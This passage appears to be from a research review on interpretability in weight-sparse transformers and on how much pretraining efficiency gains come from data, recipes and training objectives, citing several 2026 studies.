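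In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) measured the structure without searching for circuits. They deleted one weight at a time and recorded which predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight mattered. A rule counted as reliable if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. Reliable rules existed for 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training therefore makes individual weights easier to explain, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short explanation.

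The most serious problem is with circuit size as a measure, because the pruning method keeps whichever nodes give a low loss and so can assemble a mechanism that the full model does not use. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* applied the method to a nonsense task, in which the model had to end a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy.

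Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could either match the pronoun to the first name's gender or choose the gender opposite to the second name's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must have relied mainly on the first name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those found only the rule based on the second name.

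These results count against the pruning method rather than sparse training. They make the factor of 16 less certain, but they don't weaken the bracket experiment, which tested a prediction on the unpruned model. A comment on the replication suggests a stricter form of pruning, in which an adversary chooses which discarded nodes to switch off to maximize the loss. A circuit that passes this test cannot depend on discarded nodes cancelling one another out. Transfer is still largely untested because the tasks closely resemble the code or stories the models trained on.

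### How much efficiency comes from objectives

Better objectives can get more ability from the same compute, as can better data, architectures and optimisers. No published estimate appears to isolate how much of the gain comes from objectives.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, partly separate the contributions of data and model recipes. They trained small models with combinations of public datasets and recipes from 2019 to 2025, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data improved compute efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to a factor of about 44.

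The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, which both train on next-token prediction, so most of the 3.7-fold gain must come from changes other than the objective, such as architecture, optimiser and learning-rate schedule. But the study covers only pretraining, and the largest recent change in objectives is the growth of reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss cannot measure that contribution either, because it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

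Even within pretraining, a single measure can miss what an objective contributes. Multi-token prediction can slightly worsen next-token loss while making generation much faster. PolarReg shortened the training of image features, but that saving has no clear equivalent in language models. With load balancing, there is no unique way to divide the benefit between architecture and objective, because a mixture-of-experts model works poorly if the router uses only a few experts, and a balancing loss is useless without experts to balance.

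The shares may also change with scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in which mixture-of-experts models are 1.1 times as efficient as dense ones at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Patel and Han expect careful data selection to matter less for larger models, and argue that many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible. Their grid could include objectives as a third variable, but a result at 10¹⁹ operations would not establish the share at the frontier.
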